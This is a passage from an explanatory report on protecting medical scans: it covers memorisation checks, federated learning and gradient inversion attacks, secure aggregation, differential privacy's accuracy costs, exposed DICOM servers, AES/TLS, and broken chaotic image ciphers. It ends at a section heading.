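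Before releasing synthetic scans, a developer can compare each one with every training scan. Scardace and colleagues built a tool for brain MRI that does this far faster than the standard similarity measure and still works when images are shifted or differ in brightness. They note that HIPAA gives little guidance on memorisation by generators, so a US hospital that wants to publish synthetic scans largely has to decide for itself how much resemblance is acceptable.

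## Does training without pooling the scans keep them private?

Training without pooling the scans does not by itself keep them private. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its scans but sends out model updates calculated from them, and an attacker who sees an update can sometimes rebuild a scan from it. This works mainly when the update comes from one image or a handful. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server, and differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the model. That limit reduces accuracy, and researchers disagree about how strict it needs to be.

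### One round of federated learning

Suppose three hospitals want to train a chest X-ray classifier together, and one of them operates a central server.

1. The server sends the current model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own X-rays, often for one pass through its collection, which changes the weights slightly.
3. Each hospital sends back its update ΔW, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
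4. The server averages the updates, counting larger hospitals more heavily, and adds the average to the model.

new weights = old weights + Σ (nₖ / n) × ΔWₖ

Here nₖ is the number of X-rays at hospital k and n is the total. If the hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays and propose changing a weight by 0.10, 0.20 and −0.10, the server changes it by 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.11. The process then repeats, sometimes for a hundred rounds or more.

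Keeping each X-ray at its own hospital may not satisfy a regulator. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a Swedish pilot in which two health-care providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights trained at each site might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project ended without an extension. The pilot used tables of patient data, whereas such attacks usually target scans.

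### How an update can give away a scan

If a hospital trains on a single scan with the one-layer model used earlier to explain adversarial examples, an attacker can recover the whole scan exactly from the gradients. The gradient is (p − y)xᵢ for the weight on pixel xᵢ and p − y for the constant b, so dividing the first by the second gives the pixel. For example, if the model scores a healthy scan (y = 0) at p = 0.35, a pixel of 0.6 produces a gradient of 0.21 for its weight and 0.35 for b, and 0.21/0.35 = 0.6.

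If the hospital trains on two scans at once, it sends the average of their gradients, and the same division gives a blend of the two images. A blend of hundreds of scans is useless to an attacker.

Deep networks seldom allow such a simple division, so the attacker searches instead. In gradient inversion, the attacker looks for an image that would have produced the update the hospital sent:

x̂ = the x that minimises |∇_θ L(f(x; θ), y) − g|² + penalty(x)

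Here g is the gradient that the attacker reads from the update, and the penalty discourages images that look like random noise. The attacker starts from a guess, calculates the gradient it would produce, adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to g, and repeats this thousands of times. The attacker must also know θ, the weights the hospital started from, which the server always knows.

### What attackers have rebuilt from medical images

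*Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) cites an early reconstruction clear enough to show that a patient was missing a breast, a sign of past breast cancer. Early attacks like this made federated learning look very leaky, but later experiments have shown that the amount of leakage depends heavily on the conditions.

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, simulated nine hospitals that trained a shared ResNet-18 network on chest X-rays and then on retinal photographs. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 images and trained on four or eight at a time, and the ninth had one image. The "honest but curious" server followed the training protocol but tried to rebuild images from what the hospitals sent it.

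Only the ninth hospital leaked. Its reconstructed X-ray was recognisable, and the attack needed three things to produce it:

- The attacker needed the exact weights that the hospital had started from.
- The attacker did best when starting from an average chest X-ray, made from a different public collection. Without it, the result lacked a coherent anatomy.
- The attacker needed the hospital's normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale their internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and hospitals send running averages of these figures along with the weights.

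Studies disagree partly because they handle batch normalization statistics differently. A team led by Georgios Kaissis attacked medical image classifiers in 2021, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that the hospitals in that test kept these statistics fixed, which is uncommon in practice. Fixed statistics make the attacker's search easier. When hospitals update them, the attacker has to estimate them, and the errors build up with every extra training step.

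Attacks on later rounds produced images that looked more like real chest X-rays, but except at the ninth hospital, the images matched no X-ray in the training data. The attack had extracted from the model what a chest X-ray looks like in general, so a realistic image does not prove a leak.

Valadi and colleagues found that newer networks resist image reconstruction even when the hospital trains on a batch of one image. They attacked five modern designs using full-size everyday photographs, and only the transformer Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. Adding a second image to the batch reduced that picture to noise. However, they tested each design on a single image, and they warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical set-ups, which often use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, much like the configurations that did leak. In one comparison, two versions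 of ResNet-18 differed only in whether they normalised signals before or after each filter, and only one leaked.

Attacks are also still improving. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an attack on transformers that participants adapt by training a small set of extra weights. With four images in the batch, it raised the similarity between rebuilt and original images from 0.13 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. The improvement was much smaller with 16 or 32 images. The test images were not medical either, but hospitals increasingly adapt large pretrained models this way, so a batch of four is no longer a safe minimum.

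In all these attacks, the server follows the rules. A malicious server can send out a network with an extra layer that behaves like the one-layer model above, and tell hospitals to train on one image at a time. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, tried attacks by a malicious server on three medical collections and rebuilt nearly every image perfectly. When the server could change the network but not the batch size, which was 3,328 on the largest collection, it recovered fewer than 5 per cent of that collection's images. The researchers say that a hospital would notice the tampering if it inspected the network.

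### Hiding each hospital's update

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the total of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to report 0.09, 0.10 and 0.14 for one weight. A and B share the number 5.3, A and C share −2.1, and B and C share 7.4. If the first hospital in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it, A sends 3.29, B sends 2.20 and C sends −5.16. The random numbers cancel when the server adds these values, leaving the correct total of 0.33.

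- A sends 0.09 + 5.3 − 2.1 = 3.29.
- B sends 0.10 − 5.3 + 7.4 = 2.20.
- C sends 0.14 + 2.1 − 7.4 = −5.16.

The server adds these and gets 0.33, the true total, because the secret numbers cancel. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so each message alone looks random. Homomorphic encryption can do the same job and also keep the server from seeing the model's weights.

This stops the server from inverting one hospital's update, but with only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the total and read the other's. In a larger group, all the hospitals but one could work together to recover the remaining hospital's update in the same way. The server also can't check individual updates for poisoning, since it no longer sees them.

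The largest privacy gap is the model, which every hospital receives after each training round and users eventually receive too. Secure aggregation produces the same model as plain averaging, so it does not protect the finished model against membership inference, and the risks that Knolle and colleagues measured remain.

### A limit on what one patient can change

Differential privacy addresses this by adding randomness to the training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

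Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any outcome can become because one person took part. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget, so it is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. A second, small number, δ, allows for rare cases in which the factor is exceeded, and researchers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records.

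The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would make an attacker conclude "this patient was in the training data". If the patient was, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true positive rate. If not, it is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ

At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1 per cent false positive rate can identify at most 2.7 per cent of training patients, whatever the attacker knows and whatever method they use. The table ignores δ, which is tiny.

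| Privacy budget | Most true positives at 1% false positives | Most true positives at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.29 | 1.3% | 0.013% |
| ε = 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| ε = 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

At ε = 8 the formula caps the attacker's detection rate at 2,981 per cent, which is no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Applying the definition with D and D′ swapped gives a cap of 99.97 per cent. A budget of 8 therefore guarantees practically no protection against an attacker who tolerates one false alarm in a hundred, though it still constrains one who needs to be nearly certain.

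### Clipping, noise and accounting

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is the usual way to train a network under such a limit. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, in which every scan has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ for each scan separately, not just the batch average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/|gᵢ|).
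4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the weights in the direction of the result.

If the clipping limit C is 1.5, a gradient of length 6 is scaled down to a quarter of its length, and one of length 1 is unchanged. Clipping prevents any scan from shifting the total by more than C, so noise in proportion to C is enough to mask any single scan's contribution. To protect a patient with several scans, the program has to combine that patient's gradients before clipping.

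Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, and training stops when the budget runs out. A program called a privacy accountant keeps the running total. Adding up the privacy loss from every step would greatly overestimate the total. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, gives a rule of thumb in which the loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. For the roughly 180,000 steps in one large X-ray experiment, the total is about 424 times the loss from a single step, instead of 180,000 times.

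Using the finished model doesn't use up any more of the privacy budget, because its answers reveal only what the weights already contain. Mohammadi and colleagues advise hospitals to limit queries because each one uses up budget, but they explain in their theory section that this applies only to systems that go back to the original data or add fresh noise to each answer. Training the model further on the same patients does use more of the budget.

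The amount of noise a federation needs depends on who adds it. If ten hospitals each add noise of size s to their own updates, so that little can be learned from them even at the server, averaging reduces the noise to s/√10. A trusted server that added noise once, after averaging, would need only s/10, about a third as much. Secure aggregation can avoid the extra noise because each hospital adds only a small share and the server receives only the total, provided that the hospitals trust one another to add their shares.

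### What it costs in accuracy

Early results varied widely. In 2021, Ziller and colleagues found that differential privacy lowered AUC by 11 points on children's chest X-rays at ε = 0.52, but had almost no effect on outlining the liver on CT at ε = 0.12. The same year, Kaissis and colleagues combined federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy in one software package and showed that the combination could work on children's chest X-rays.

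Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, then tested the method at hospital scale on 193,311 radiologist-labelled chest X-rays and 1,625 abdominal CTs, about half of them from patients with pancreatic cancer. The table shows their results alongside the 2021 X-ray figures and those of two studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, with the budget in brackets.

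| Task | Measure | No privacy | Looser budget | Stricter budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, eight findings | AUC | 0.897 | 0.874 (7.89) | 0.831 (0.29) |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (8) | 0.956 (1.06) |
| Pneumonia in children's X-rays | AUC | 0.960 | 0.882 (2.69) | 0.848 (0.52) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (10) | 81.6% (1) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (10) | 43% (3) |

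This fits the review's overall finding that models usually stay close to their normal accuracy at an ε of about 10 but often become much less accurate at about 1. The loss is smallest for chest imaging and largest for small or varied datasets.

The large X-ray result looks better than it is for two reasons. The network had already trained on 210,652 X-rays from the MIMIC collection without privacy protection, and adding privacy protection reduced performance more without that pretraining. The patients in MIMIC also got no privacy guarantee. Ziller and colleagues refused to pretrain on medical databases in their 2023 study, calling it unacceptable because it could leak those patients' data instead.

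The privacy budget for the X-rays also applies to each image rather than each patient, and the collection has about 4.3 images per patient. A general rule for converting to a per-patient guarantee multiplies ε by the number of images and raises δ even faster. For a patient with four X-rays, an ε of 0.29 becomes about 1.2, which is still strong. With an ε of 7.89, the rule pushes δ above 1 and so gives no guarantee, though a finer calculation might still give some. The CT figures do not have this problem because each scan came from a different person.

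### Do small patient groups pay more?

A patient who differs from the others tends to produce a long gradient, which clipping shortens, and the added noise then hides a signal that only a few patients support. Membership inference often exposes these same patients most, so those who would benefit most from the protection could also be harmed most by its side effects.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that privacy hurt accuracy for rare findings and small patient groups less than they had feared. On the X-rays, the loss of accuracy from privacy had almost no correlation with how common a finding was (r = 0.06). The loss was larger for findings that the non-private model already diagnosed less accurately. Accuracy was highest for patients under 30, the smallest age group, and their advantage grew as the privacy budget tightened. The researchers think this is because younger patients hold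 still and breathe in properly, which gives clearer X-rays. Accuracy was slightly lower for patients over 70 than for others, with or without privacy. On the much smaller CT collection, older patients began to get less accurate results than others at privacy budgets of about 1 and below.

The X-ray result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The correlation covers only eight findings, none of them truly rare, and the fairness analysis did not cover race. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness under differential privacy in medicine, and one of them, on speech recordings, found that differential privacy hurt some age groups more than others. I would not advise a hospital to rely on the X-ray result for a rare disease.

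Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, propose giving patients different levels of protection. Each hospital runs gradient inversion on its own scans, then adds more noise for those that are easiest to rebuild. On a COVID-19 collection at ε = 1, the resulting model classified 59 per cent of images correctly, compared with 42 and 45 per cent for two earlier methods, and the rebuilt images resembled the originals less. However, the hospital calculates each scan's share of the privacy budget from the scan itself, without adding noise to that calculation, so the amount of noise could reveal something about the patient.

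### Is a huge budget better than none?

In 2023, Ziller and colleagues trained models with privacy budgets of up to a trillion, which most privacy researchers would call meaningless. They used RadImageNet, which has 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, along with 10,015 skin photographs and 131 liver CTs. The classification scores below are correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The outline scores measure overlap with a specialist's outline, also out of 100.

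| Privacy budget | RadImageNet | Skin photographs | Liver outline | Liver tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| ε = 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| ε = 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| ε = 10⁹ (10¹² for RadImageNet) | 70.8 | 52.0 | 91.2 | 29.7 |
| None | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |

On the two small collections, any budget that privacy researchers would take seriously ruined the model, while a budget of a billion did not measurably reduce its performance. The malicious server rebuilt nearly every image when training used no noise, but with the trace of noise added at a budget of a billion, it rebuilt none to a similarity of 80 per cent. Ziller and colleagues concluded that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

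Noise too weak to hide whether a scan was used in training can still make that scan hard to reconstruct. For RadImageNet, the noise in the attack test had σ = 0.67 at ε = 1 and σ = 0.054 at ε = 10¹², so a privacy budget a trillion times larger reduced the noise only about twelvefold. Suppose a network has 4.9 million weights and the hospital trains on one scan. An attacker who already has the scan knows the direction of its gradient and can check that direction alone, where the signal is 1/0.054, or about 18, times as strong as the noise, so the attacker can easily tell that the scan was used. An attacker who wants to rebuild an unknown scan has to deal with the noise in every weight at once, and the total length of that noise is 0.054 × √4,900,000, or about 120, times that of the clipped gradient.

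Ziller and colleagues argue that only the second attacker matters, since someone who already has the scan has little reason to attack the model. That reasoning fails when the secret is whether a patient's scan was in the training data, as in Knolle's example of a cancer model. Kaissis, who co-wrote the 2023 study, later helped lead the audit by Knolle and colleagues, which treats disclosure of membership as a serious risk.

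A huge privacy budget also protects only against the attacks that people have tried. At ε = 10⁹, the proven limit on reconstruction is 100 per cent, so a better attack could in principle recover everything. For example, an attacker who concentrated the image in fewer weights would face less noise. With a still larger budget of ε = 10¹⁵, the tested attack rebuilt 39 per cent of the liver images almost perfectly. Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their results as permission to use a budget of any size.

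Budgets between these extremes can still give a real guarantee against reconstruction, even where the simple membership limit is useless. At ε = 8, the worst-case chance of reconstruction was 0.04 per cent for RadImageNet, 1.2 per cent for the skin photographs and 18 per cent for the liver CTs. The same budget therefore protects some collections much better than others, and a hospital cannot judge how safe its patients are from a supplier's ε alone.

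A developer who would otherwise use no noise should add a small amount, which barely reduces accuracy and blocks the known reconstruction attacks, but should not describe this as a privacy guarantee. Where membership alone would reveal a diagnosis, the developer needs a privacy budget of about 1, and the table shows that a single hospital with a hundred scans can't reach that without losing too much accuracy. A federation can help because, with more patients, each scan enters training less often, so the same budget requires less noise.

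## How should scans be encrypted in storage and in transit?

In January 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark searched the internet for DICOM servers and found 3,979 that accepted connections from strangers without a password or encryption. Hospitals can already protect scans with TLS when they travel over a network and AES when they are in storage, as banks do with their data. Many researchers have instead designed ciphers specifically for medical images, but other researchers have broken a number of them, and AES was much faster in a direct comparison.

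### Open servers

In *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues first found 6,646 addresses that seemed to run DICOM. Many were probably decoys, fake servers that security researchers set up to watch attackers. A real machine rarely offers DICOM on more than three of the five network ports the team tried, but 1,103 addresses answered on all five. Removing these and other suspicious responses cut the count by 39 per cent, to 4,021. Of those, 42 refused the connection and 3,979 accepted it.

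The team sent only a harmless test message and never asked for patient records, so the count doesn't show how many servers held real scans. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, asked each server for its first patient record and checked only whether the request succeeded. It did on 1,780 services, some of which were probably decoys that this study did not filter out.

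Two other groups have made similar counts. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a study by Huq and Alves for the security company TrendAI, used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Ridley (2017) reports in *Cybersecurity remains a problem in radiology* that a team at Massachusetts General Hospital scanned about 4 billion addresses in 2014 and again in 2016 and 2017.

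| Date | Source of the count | DICOM services found | Accepted a stranger's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Massachusetts General Hospital | 2,774 | 719 |
| 2016–17 | Massachusetts General Hospital | 2,782 | 821 |
| October 2025 | Brüggemann and colleagues | 9,141 | 4,562 |
| November–December 2025 | Huq and Alves | 3,627 | about 3,611 |
| January 2026 | Yaben and colleagues | 4,021 | 3,979 |

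The counts differ partly because the studies used different methods. Many DICOM servers accept a connection only if the caller gives the server's AE title, a name of up to 16 characters. Brüggemann and colleagues tried one common title, which 3,355 servers rejected as wrong. Yaben and colleagues tried up to five. The table therefore can't show how fast the problem has grown, but nothing in it suggests that hospitals have solved it since 2014.

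AE titles make poor passwords because software manuals often print them and some hospital directories give them out. Brüggemann and colleagues found 170 directory servers that listed AE titles to anyone who asked.

Encryption is almost as rare as good access control. Brüggemann and colleagues tried every service with and without TLS, and 4.6 per cent supported it. More than a quarter of those used the outdated versions 1.0 or 1.1. Huq and Alves found five servers out of 3,627 on the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, though others may use TLS on a different port. The figure of zero from Yaben and colleagues is less informative because their probe seems to have used only the unencrypted protocol, so it would have missed any server that required TLS.

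Attackers can easily find these servers, and some people are looking for them. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoys for 324 days and recorded 15 requests for all patient records, each of which returned the 50 fake patients. Twelve came from an academic institution, which states on its website that its internet scans are not malicious. The number of would-be thieves may be higher, because Shodan had labelled both machines as decoys and a careful attacker would have avoided them.

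Warnings to the owners had little effect. Brüggemann and colleagues wrote to 550 addresses about 5,806 machines and received 26 replies, 13 of which said the machine was a decoy. Four weeks later, the number of DICOM services had fallen by 1.6 per cent.

### What TLS and AES do

TLS (Transport Layer Security) sets up a protected connection between two machines. When a scanner sends a CT to the PACS, it works roughly as follows:

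1. The PACS presents a certificate like those that accompany signatures, and the scanner checks that an authority it trusts issued it. In mutual TLS, the scanner presents one too, and the PACS turns away devices it doesn't know.
2. The two machines agree on a secret key without ever sending it.
3. They encrypt everything that follows with that key.

The second step needs only remainders. Suppose both machines know the public numbers 23 and 5. The scanner picks the secret number 7 and sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The PACS picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The scanner calculates 10⁷ mod 23, the PACS calculates 17³ mod 23, and both get 14. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but not 14. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers large enough to rule that out on today's computers.

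For the encryption itself, both TLS and storage systems usually use AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a key of 128 or 256 bits. In its most common mode, the software uses AES to encrypt a running count, which produces a keystream k of random-looking bytes. It then combines the keystream with the scan p using XOR (⊕), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

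c = p ⊕ k,  p = c ⊕ k

Applying the same keystream twice restores the scan. The count starts from a number that the software must never reuse with the same key.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted scan, so an attacker who can't decrypt a CT could still change a chosen pixel value by 1,024 units. AES-GCM, the usual choice, encrypts in counter mode and adds an authentication tag, a code calculated from the encrypted data and the secret key. If the tag doesn't match, the receiver rejects the file. The tag can also cover the patient's identity number, which stops an attacker from moving an encrypted scan to another patient's record. It can't replace a digital signature, because both sides hold the key and either could have created the tag.

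### Where the keys go

A hospital that encrypts its archive must keep the keys safe and available for as long as it keeps the scans. The usual arrangement is to encrypt each examination with its own AES key, then encrypt that key with a master key that stays inside a tamper-resistant device. When a radiologist opens a scan, the PACS sends the device a request to decrypt that examination's key, which the device can log.

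This also means that replacing a master key takes little computation. An archive of a million examinations may hold hundreds of terabytes of images, but its examination keys, at 32 bytes each, total 32 megabytes. The hospital re-encrypts only the keys, not the images. If the hospital loses the master key and has no backup, though, it can no longer decrypt the archive.

Encrypted storage protects scans if someone steals a disk or copies a backup. It does not protect an open server, because a running PACS decrypts scans for any user it accepts. Yaben and colleagues sensibly recommend encrypting stored files, but their supporting example is an earlier network scan that retrieved patient data from exposed servers. Those servers would have returned the data even if their disks had been encrypted. They needed a login check and a firewall.

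### Why hospitals leave the protection off

The designers of DICOM assumed a trusted network. Oleg Pianykh, who led the Massachusetts General Hospital scans, said that security features arrived only after hospitals had installed DICOM devices everywhere. Suppliers may still assume in their documents that the customer provides a secure environment, and he thought many small clinics did not know this was their responsibility.

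Medical imaging products often ship with protection turned off. Yaben and colleagues installed six products from five suppliers. Most started an unencrypted server automatically, none required a login for DICOM connections, and none encrypted stored files. Hospitals share the blame, because someone still had to open the firewall before the server could be reached from outside. Most suppliers the team contacted were resistant or sceptical, some blamed their customers, and one marked the messages as spam.

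Brüggemann and colleagues give a better reason for not encrypting scans. As with signatures, someone has to renew the certificates, and a scanner with an expired certificate may lose its connection to the PACS during an emergency. Old scanners from many companies make renewal harder. The researchers conclude that encryption inside the hospital may not be worth the risk.

That conclusion goes too far for a hospital with competent IT staff. An intruder inside the building can read unencrypted scans, as Mirsky and colleagues did with their hidden device, and software can warn staff months before a certificate expires. If a scanner is too old to support TLS, the kind of add-on computer that signs its images can also encrypt its traffic. A small clinic without such staff should first take its DICOM server off the internet. Yaben and colleagues found no service that needed to be on the internet,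 and doctors who work remotely can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which requires them to log in first.

### Ciphers designed for images

Since the mid-1990s, many researchers have tried to design ciphers for images, mostly using chaotic maps. A chaotic map is a simple formula whose results look random and change completely if the starting value changes slightly. *Medical Image Encryption Using Chaotic Mechanisms*, a 2025 review, recommends such ciphers for PACS and telemedicine on the grounds that they suit large files, need little computation and have a huge number of possible keys.

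The best-known example is the logistic map:

xₙ₊₁ = a × xₙ × (1 − xₙ)

The logistic map behaves chaotically for most values of a between about 3.57 and 4. Suppose the secret key is a = 3.99 and x₀ = 0.4. The next eight values are 0.958, 0.162, 0.542, 0.991, 0.037, 0.143, 0.489 and 0.997. If x₀ were 0.400001 instead, the sequence would look unrelated to this one after about 20 steps. A typical cipher uses the sequence in two ways, shown here on four pixels with the values 52, 60, 200 and 35.

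1. Shuffling: the program ranks the first four chaotic values from smallest to largest. The second is smallest, followed by the third, first and fourth, so the pixels move into the order 60, 200, 52, 35.
2. Masking: the program multiplies the other four values by 256 and rounds down, which gives the keystream 9, 36, 125, 255. XOR with the shuffled pixels gives 53, 236, 73, 220.

The receiver, who knows a and x₀, generates the same numbers and reverses both steps. Published designs use more rounds and more complicated maps, and often add a step that makes each masked value depend on the previous one.

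### What the test scores measure

Papers on these ciphers usually report three statistics, one of which is entropy. It measures how evenly an encrypted image uses the 256 grey levels, and its maximum is 8 bits. *Enhancing medical image privacy in IoT with bit-plane level encryption* reports that encryption raised the entropy of a head CT from 5.68 to 7.9987, and concludes that the method is robust against entropy attacks.

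The other two compare the encrypted versions of two scans that differ in a single pixel. NPCR is the share of pixels that differ between the encrypted versions, and UACI is the average size of the difference as a share of the maximum, 255. The ideal scores are those of two unrelated random images. Such images have a 1/256 chance of matching at any given pixel, so the ideal NPCR is 255/256, or 99.61 per cent. Two random values from 0 to 255 differ by 85.3 on average, so the ideal UACI is 85.3/255, or 33.46 per cent.

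An encryption method can get ideal entropy, NPCR and UACI scores without keeping scans private. If a hospital encrypted scans with AES, using a new random starting value each time, and published the key on its website, the scores would still be ideal because the encrypted images would look random, but anyone could decrypt them.

A high entropy also doesn't rule out keystream reuse, which is an easy mistake to make in practice. Suppose a hospital masks every scan with the same keystream and skips the shuffling. Each encrypted scan looks random, with an entropy near 8 if the keystream is even. But a patient who has both the original and encrypted versions of their own scan can calculate the keystream as k = c ⊕ p, where c is the encrypted pixel and p is the original. If a pixel of 60 became 53, the keystream value there is 9. If another patient's encrypted scan has 180 at the same place, the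 original value was 180 ⊕ 9 = 189. Repeating this for every pixel decrypts any other scan of the same size.

*Image Encryption Using Chaotic Maps* (Dinu and Frunzete, 2025) uses a scheme of this kind, which masks the image without shuffling it, so it is safe only if every image gets a new keystream. AES in the mode described above has the same weakness, so its starting number must never repeat.

Shuffling doesn't help much. An attacker may be able to get a few images of their own encrypted, perhaps by sending them to the archive from a clinic. If so, an all-black image reveals the keystream, because every pixel is zero before and after shuffling. To learn where each pixel moves, the attacker numbers the 262,144 positions of a 512 × 512 image and splits each number into three values from 0 to 255, which three more images can carry. Four images therefore break the scheme, however long the key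 is. This version would fail the NPCR test, because changing one pixel of a scan changes only one encrypted pixel. Designers add the dependence between neighbouring values to pass the test, but *Security Measurement of a Medical Communication Scheme based on Chaos* (2019) describes an earlier attack that cancelled this effect by comparing encrypted images and then recovered the shuffle.

Hütter, Preishuber and colleagues (*Weaknesses in Security Considerations Related to Chaos-Based Image Encryption*, 2016) demonstrated the problem by building deliberately weak ciphers. They encrypted 128 images with 100 random keys each and compared every encrypted image with its original, as papers in this field often do. One cipher, which masked the image with a short repeating key, scored above 99 per cent on NPCR, although a person could still recognise the picture. Another, with a key of only 32 bits,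 scored better than the chaotic ciphers on both NPCR and UACI.

Two years later, the same group extended this work in *Depreciating Motivation and Empirical Security Analysis of Chaos-Based Image and Video Encryption* (Preishuber, Hütter and colleagues, 2018). They argued that any cipher should pass the statistical tests, but that passing them cannot show a cipher is secure. They also questioned the two main reasons for using chaotic ciphers, better security and less computation.

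### Ciphers that others have broken

In a typical case, Hua, Yi and Zhou (2018) claimed high security for the cipher in *Medical image encryption using high-speed scrambling and pixel adaptive diffusion*, partly because it could encrypt the same image differently each time with the same key. Chen, Tang and Ye (2020), in *Cryptanalysis and improvement of medical image encryption using high-speed scrambling*, rewrote the cipher as a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve to recover the image. They then proposed an improved version.

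More recent work follows the same pattern. *Cryptanalysis and improvement of a video cryptosystem via chaos* describes how an attacker without the key can decrypt video encrypted with a chaotic cipher, then suggests six improvements. *Cryptanalysis and design for a family of plaintext-non-delayed chaotic ciphers* (2025) breaks a three-stage cipher from this family in four ways and proposes a replacement.

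Long keys can also give less protection than designers claim. *Towards accurate keyspace analysis of chaos-based image ciphers* (Abba, Teh and Alawida, 2024) examined 15 recent ciphers and found obvious problems in five. The designers of one claimed 2⁴⁹⁹ possible keys, but an attacker would have to try only about 2⁸⁴, fewer than the 2¹²⁸ that standards bodies treat as a minimum. Another calculated its whole key from the image, so anyone who had the image could work out the key.

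The third example, a medical cipher, matters less. Its designers claimed 2⁷¹⁶ keys, but Abba and colleagues put the number at 2²⁷⁸ if the attacker knows the cipher's substitution tables. That is still too many keys to try, so this correction alone does not break the cipher.

A chaotic cipher may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it. There were so few attacks on image ciphers in 2018 that Li, Zhang and Xie (2019) could survey nearly all of them in *When an attacker meets a cipher-image in 2018*. *Privacy-Preserving for Images in Satellite Communications* (2024), a review that favours chaotic encryption, notes that these ciphers have received far less scrutiny than AES. Cryptographers have studied AES for more than 25 years and know of no practical way to break it.

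Some newer designs use standard parts. *Medical Image Encryption via CSPRNG–HKDF Key Scheduling* (Erdoğan and Doğan, 2026) starts from a random 256-bit secret, derives keys from it with a standard method and uses an established cipher component in the final stage. This is better practice, but it is unclear what the chaotic map adds, since the standard parts, if secure, could protect the scan by themselves.

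### Is AES too slow for scans?

In tests by Dinu and Frunzete, the standard cipher AES encrypted images much faster than three chaotic maps did, although designers of image ciphers often say that scans are too large for standard encryption. On an ordinary laptop, using 100 colour images of 512 × 512 pixels, AES took about 0.01 seconds per image and the chaotic maps took 0.42 to 0.72 seconds. At those speeds, a CT of 157 million two-byte values would take about 4 seconds with AES and 3 to 5 minutes with the chaotic maps.

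Their chaotic programs may have been poorly optimised, and the times include generating the keystream, so a better version might narrow the gap. But AES can also go faster, because most modern processors have circuits for it. Software that uses them encrypts more than a gigabyte a second, so the CT would take a fraction of a second. *A new algorithm for multiple medical image encryption*, a 2025 paper, presents 0.1 seconds for a 256 × 256 image as fast enough for real-time use. At that rate, the CT would take more than two and a half minutes, even if that image had three colour channels.

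A second proposal is to encrypt only the part of the scan that matters. Subathra and Thanikaiselvan (2025), in *Enhanced security for medical images using a new 5D hyper chaotic map*, use a neural network to find the critical region and use statistics from that region to initialize their chaotic sequence. Selective encryption made some sense when computers were slow, but running the network could now easily take longer than encrypting the whole scan with AES. If a method leaves the rest of the image readable, the ribs could still identify the patient, and any lesion the network misses would remain visible.

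The similarity of neighbouring pixels, a common argument against AES, is a problem only if the software encrypts every 16-byte block separately and in the same way. Identical blocks of black background then produce identical encrypted blocks, and the patient's outline remains visible in the encrypted scan. The running count prevents this by giving every block a different piece of keystream.

*Compression of Encrypted Visual Data*, by Gschwandtner, Uhl and Wild, identified one advantage of chaotic shuffling over AES. Someone without the key can compress the encrypted image with some loss of quality, and the owner can still decrypt it. The same compression would destroy an AES-encrypted image. But shuffling is suitable only when security requirements are low, and a hospital can avoid the problem by compressing scans before encrypting them.

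### Scans that must stay secret for decades

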